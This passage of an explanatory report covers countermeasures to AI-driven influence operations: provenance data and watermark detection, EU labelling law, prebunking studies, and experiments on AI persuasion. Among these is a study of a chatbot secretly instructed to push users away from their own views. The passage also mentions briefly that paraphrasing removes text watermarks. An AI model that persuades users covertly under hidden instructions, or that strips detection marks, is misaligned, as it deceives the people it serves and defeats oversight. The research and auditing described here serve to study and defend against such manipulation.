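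Schroeder and colleagues also propose outside audits of platforms' detection, because fake engagement can raise a platform's revenue. They also call for action against companies that sell manipulation, which were involved in the French, Israeli and Turkish cases. A supplier with an office and clients may be easier to pressure than a government agency.

### Provenance data and watermarks

Generators can also mark what they make so that the channel can recognise it. The best-known system of signed provenance data is C2PA, an industry standard also called Content Credentials. The generator attaches a record of which tool made an image or video, and signs the record together with a digital fingerprint of the file. As with a DKIM signature on an email, anyone can check who signed it and whether the file has changed since.

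The record is easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many platforms strip it when a user uploads a picture. It can't be attached to a phone call, so it would not have reached the voters who heard Joe Biden's cloned voice. A missing record doesn't show that a picture is fake, because most genuine photographs don't have one.

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, such as tiny changes to an image's pixels, and can survive some copying. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, showed how to put one in text. Before the model chooses each word, software uses the previous word and a secret rule to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" one, then nudges the model towards green. If the lists are equally long, about half of a human writer's words will be green by chance. The detector measures how far a text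 departs from that:

z = (green words − T/2) / √(T/4)

T is the total number of words. If 140 words in a 200-word article are green, z is 5.7, which would almost never happen by chance. If 21 words in a 30-word comment are green, the share is the same 70%, but z is only 2.2. About 2% of human comments of that length would score at least as high. On a platform where people write a million such comments a day, a detector that flagged scores of 2.2 or higher would wrongly flag about 20,000 of them. Text watermarks are therefore least reliable for the short comments that many covert campaigns produce.

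Rewriting the text with another model can also remove the watermark, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch off the software that adds it. The cult leader's defenders in Argentina edited one ChatGPT article just enough to remove its em dashes.

### What the EU now requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that supply AI generators to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. Generators already on the market by that date had until early December to comply. The requirement also covers open-weight systems, although their suppliers can't stop users from removing the mark.

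People and organisations that use AI professionally have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, audio or video of people, places or events. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

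The exception for reviewed text spares newspapers from labelling every article that an editor has checked. A firm such as LKM could try to use it too by having an employee approve each article. An AI label would not reveal the main deception, which is that the journalists are invented. Article 50 also does not require platforms to show users the marks that generators add, but the Digital Services Act lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the steps that very large platforms can take to reduce risks.

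### Unlabelled advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Even campaigns that operate openly often don't label their AI-made advertisements. Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which studies political advertising, found 220 video advertisements made at least partly with AI. More than 70% didn't disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (2026). The true share may be higher, because researchers can easily find advertisements that disclose their use of AI but may miss convincing ones that don't.

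Leaving out the label wasn't necessarily illegal, since the rules vary by state, and it wasn't always misleading. Some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, while others made deepfakes, including one of a Senate candidate in Texas delivering a fabricated monologue. A rule that treats both uses alike could require the same label for a generated sunset as for a fabricated speech. A narrower rule for realistic depictions of real people would cover the more serious deception and burden fewer advertisers.

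Foreign operators also tried to reach American voters that year. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reported that Meta had removed 35 accounts run from Iran, whose operators posed as ordinary Americans and posted memes critical of Republicans. About 79,400 accounts followed the network on Instagram. Only some of its posts were AI-generated, and a label on those would not have shown followers that a supposed activist from Atlanta was writing from Iran.

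## Preparing audiences for manipulation

Platforms miss some fake activists, so researchers have also tried to prepare the people who read their posts. Psychological inoculation, also called prebunking, takes its name from vaccination. It shows people a weakened, harmless example of a manipulation technique and explains how it works before they encounter the real thing. A typical lesson begins by warning people that someone may try to mislead them.

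Teaching people to recognise manipulation techniques has a practical advantage over fact-checking, because nobody has to predict future rumours or decide which political claims are true. Fact-checks also arrive late, don't reach many of the people who saw the original claim, and don't always undo its effect.

### Ninety-second lessons

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) reported the best-known test in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. They worked with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to make five short videos about common manipulation techniques, using jokes and invented examples to avoid taking political sides.

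In six laboratory experiments, 6,464 Americans watched either one of these videos or a video about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post appeared at random in a manipulative version or a neutral one on the same subject. The researchers measured the gap between people's ratings of the two kinds. The table shows how much the videos widened that gap in the first five experiments, in standard deviations.

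| Technique in the video | Recognising the technique | Judging what to trust | Choosing what to share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10* |
| False choices | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10* | 0.11* |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

(*Chance could explain these differences.)

An improvement of 0.5 standard deviations means that the average viewer did better than about 69% of the control group, and an improvement of 0.2 means better than about 58%. The videos therefore helped people name a technique more than they changed what they said they would share. The sixth experiment repeated the test of the emotional language video and found somewhat larger effects.

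The team then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. The ads reached about 5.4 million Americans who had recently watched political or news videos, 967,000 of whom watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube showed some of these viewers a headline and asked which technique it used. Viewers recognised about 5% more of the techniques than people who hadn't seen a video. The effect size was 0.09, just under the 0.10 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

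On the study's scale, an effect of 0.09 means at most 4.5 extra correct answers per 100 viewers. At five cents a view, each extra correct answer cost at least $1.10. That is cheap if the lesson lasts, but the typical viewer answered only 18 hours after watching.

Even this small gain may be an overestimate. People could skip the advertisement, and fewer than one in five watched it. Those who did may have been more attentive than the comparison group. Every test headline also contained a manipulation technique, so a viewer who had learned to see "emotional language" everywhere would have answered those questions correctly.

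### Does the lesson last?

A later field test, funded by Google's Jigsaw, found a much larger and longer-lasting effect. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 Instagram users in Britain. In a quiz on the app, viewers were 21 percentage points more likely than a control group to identify manipulation in a headline, and the effect persisted for five months. But the result is based on 806 people, and those who stop to answer an Instagram quiz are probably more interested in the subject than most.

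Recognising a trick in a quiz is also easier than noticing it while scrolling. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) examined whether lessons about emotional manipulation carry over to a feed, and found that they had limited effect there. This finding is more relevant to covert campaigns than quiz results are, because nothing prompts people to check those campaigns' posts for manipulation.

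One such campaign reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections, and at that scale even a small side effect would matter. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 19,735 people that tested the campaign's three videos.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

The main criticism of inoculation is that it may make people distrust true items as well. A reader who rejects more false headlines after a lesson may have got better at telling true from false, or may now reject more headlines of both kinds. Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure these two changes separately.

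It assumes that every headline arouses some degree of suspicion. False ones arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap. The reader rejects any headline above a personal cut-off. A warier reader lowers the cut-off, and so rejects more headlines of both kinds. For a more discerning reader, the two groups are further apart. The usual measure of that distance is:

d′ = z(share of false headlines rejected) − z(share of true headlines rejected)

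Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(5%) is −1.64. With invented numbers, a lesson might have either of these results:

| | False headlines rejected | True headlines rejected | Gap | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the lesson | 30% | 5% | 25 points | 1.1 |
| After, if the reader is only warier | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 1.1 |
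| After, if the reader is more discerning | 60% | 5% | 55 points | 1.9 |

The warier reader flags twice as many false headlines, and the gap between the shares of false and true headlines flagged also grows. Yet d′, which measures the ability to tell the two apart, stays the same. Roozenbeek and colleagues measured a similar gap, between average ratings, so greater wariness could explain part of their laboratory results.

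When most items are true, greater wariness can lead readers to reject many more true items along with the false ones. In a feed of 1,000 headlines, 50 of them false, the warier reader would reject 15 more false headlines than before and about 140 more true ones.

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, two browser games that teach people how misinformation works. It used receiver operating characteristic analysis, which treats each point on the rating scale as a possible cut-off and doesn't assume that ratings of true and fake news follow bell curves of equal width. When the true and fake items were comparable, the games didn't make players better at telling them apart, but did make them call more of both kinds false.

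*Re-examining the bad news game* reports a more mixed result from about 14,000 online players of Bad News, whose discrimination between true and false headlines improved by 0.17 standard deviations while their general suspicion rose by 0.40. The study had no control group, and players rated the same headlines before and after playing. A new test with Indian headlines found no evidence of better discrimination.

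Supporters of inoculation can respond with *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which applied the same theory to 33 experiments with 37,025 people. It found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable from unreliable information without making them more suspicious overall.

But Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that all 33 experiments came from the proponents' own research group. If the group's fake items were easier to spot than real misinformation, every experiment would share that flaw, and running more of them wouldn't help. He also cites Hoes and colleagues (2024), who collected their own data and found that people became more suspicious but no better at telling true from false.

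Given the reply, it seems less likely that the videos breed general distrust. It's still unclear whether they help with realistic material, and other groups will need to test that. Some campaigns also contain little that a trained reader could spot. The Russian network that promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles deceived people about who was sharing them, and a lesson on scapegoating wouldn't help readers notice that.

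### AI against debate champions

How much protection audiences need depends on how easily AI can change their minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

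| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models, in the first two experiments | 13.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. No individual human in these two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

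Speed seems to explain most of the difference. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. The slower AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were poor at spotting false claims.

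Inoculation videos teach people to recognise techniques such as emotional language and false choices. They may be less useful against a model that persuades by presenting many facts, because it can do so without those techniques.

Other comparisons also favour AI. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Hackenburg and colleagues also had an AI and professional fundraisers ask people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

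Most of the effect on opinions faded, though. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

### Eight weeks of hints

Participants in those experiments had agreed to have a political conversation for pay. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general assistant, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

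For the next eight weeks, some participants used an assistant secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary assistant. At the end, some of this second group also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | Equivalent change in support |
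| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point figure could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. Results on the more sensitive attitude scale do suggest a small real effect.

The covert assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had done so with only a third of its users. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics for all participants, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered the subject. Overall, basic income came up in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

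Lack of exposure explains only part of the tenfold difference between the two effects. Assignment to the covert assistant raised the share of people who received its argument by 51 percentage points. If the assistant affected only people who received its argument, its effect on them was about 0.07 standard deviations (0.034 / 0.51). That is twice the overall effect, but about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

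The covert assistant's weaker message probably explains most of the remaining gap. It wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Timing may matter too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people had heard the covert argument days or weeks earlier. If the 21 points faded as quickly as the effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured, about 3 would remain after several months.

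Persuading harder made the assistant less appealing to users, who rated the covert version as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could still persuade people more than this experiment did, for example by training a model to persuade instead of only instructing it to. The participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasion. But the effect could be smaller outside the study, because the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week and picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to change.

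### Reaching people is the harder part

The experiments fit together once reach and persuasiveness are separate terms:

Average change in opinion = share of people reached × average change among them

The effect of an AI persuasion campaign on average opinion depends on the share of people who talk to the AI and how far each of them moves. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the second under favourable conditions. Velez and colleagues let both vary and found that both were small. Suppose a covert operator persuades one voter in 1,000 to spend 14 minutes discussing a policy with an AI. Even if each of those voters moves by 12.9 points, average opinion moves by about 0.013 points, and most of that will fade.

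The Russian Twitter campaign of 2016 also struggled to reach a wide audience. Exposure to its posts was so concentrated that the average user in the most exposed 1% saw more than 200 times as many as the average user outside it. Eady and colleagues (2023) found no effect on opinions, though they could have missed a small one. Modern AI can hold a conversation, whereas those accounts mostly broadcast posts, but better writing doesn't give an operator a bigger audience.

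A company that already has millions of users is in a stronger position. Velez and colleagues note that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. Scammers may also benefit more than political operators, because people looking for love or a job will talk to them for weeks. The donation experiment is the closest evidence for this, though giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from sending your savings to a stranger.

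### Labels that change nothing

In addition to the rules on marking content described earlier, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires chatbot providers to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI. The best experiments suggest that this knowledge doesn't make people harder to persuade.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which written policy messages shifted readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Labels naming an AI or a human as the author did not significantly change that shift, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, so disbelief in the labels can't explain the result.

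Earlier findings were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, includes a study in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. But people can think less of an argument because an AI wrote it and still be persuaded by it, so such ratings are a poor substitute for measuring people's views before and after they read it.

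In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested labels in live conversation by giving 1,500 British adults the same persuasive chatbot and varying only what people learned about it.

| What people saw | Average shift, in points |
| --- | --- |
| No label | 12.6 |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

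The label added almost no information, since at least 98% of every group recognised that they were talking to an AI. Labels might have more effect in a social media feed, where AI authorship is less obvious. People who also read the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal, argued back more and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot.

### A warning before the conversation

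A general warning is more practical than one based on a chatbot's specific instructions, which a covert operator won't publish. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested general warnings in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a conversation with a chatbot, some participants were told that someone can instruct a chatbot to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present information selectively. These warnings cut the change in people's views by about 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would take added no clear benefit.

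The warning didn't significantly reduce trust in AI generally. This is reassuring but doesn't fully answer the criticism of inoculation, because every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade. To tell whether the warning improves people's judgement or makes them suspicious in general, researchers would also have to warn people before they talk to a chatbot that gives a balanced account, and see whether they learn less from it.

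Warnings may also work less well outside politics. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a shopping experiment in which about 61% of people chose a promoted product when a chatbot pushed it. With a "Sponsored" label and an explanation beforehand, 55.5% still did. Instructing the chatbot to hide its intent reduced the figure much more, to 40.7%. Covert persuasion was also less effective in the basic income experiment.

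Users would probably start to ignore a permanent warning. Even the covert assistant that Velez and colleagues built raised its subject in only about one conversation in 30, so the warning would have been irrelevant in the other 29. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers have shifted politically. Such audits could find hidden instructions without requiring every user to stay suspicious.
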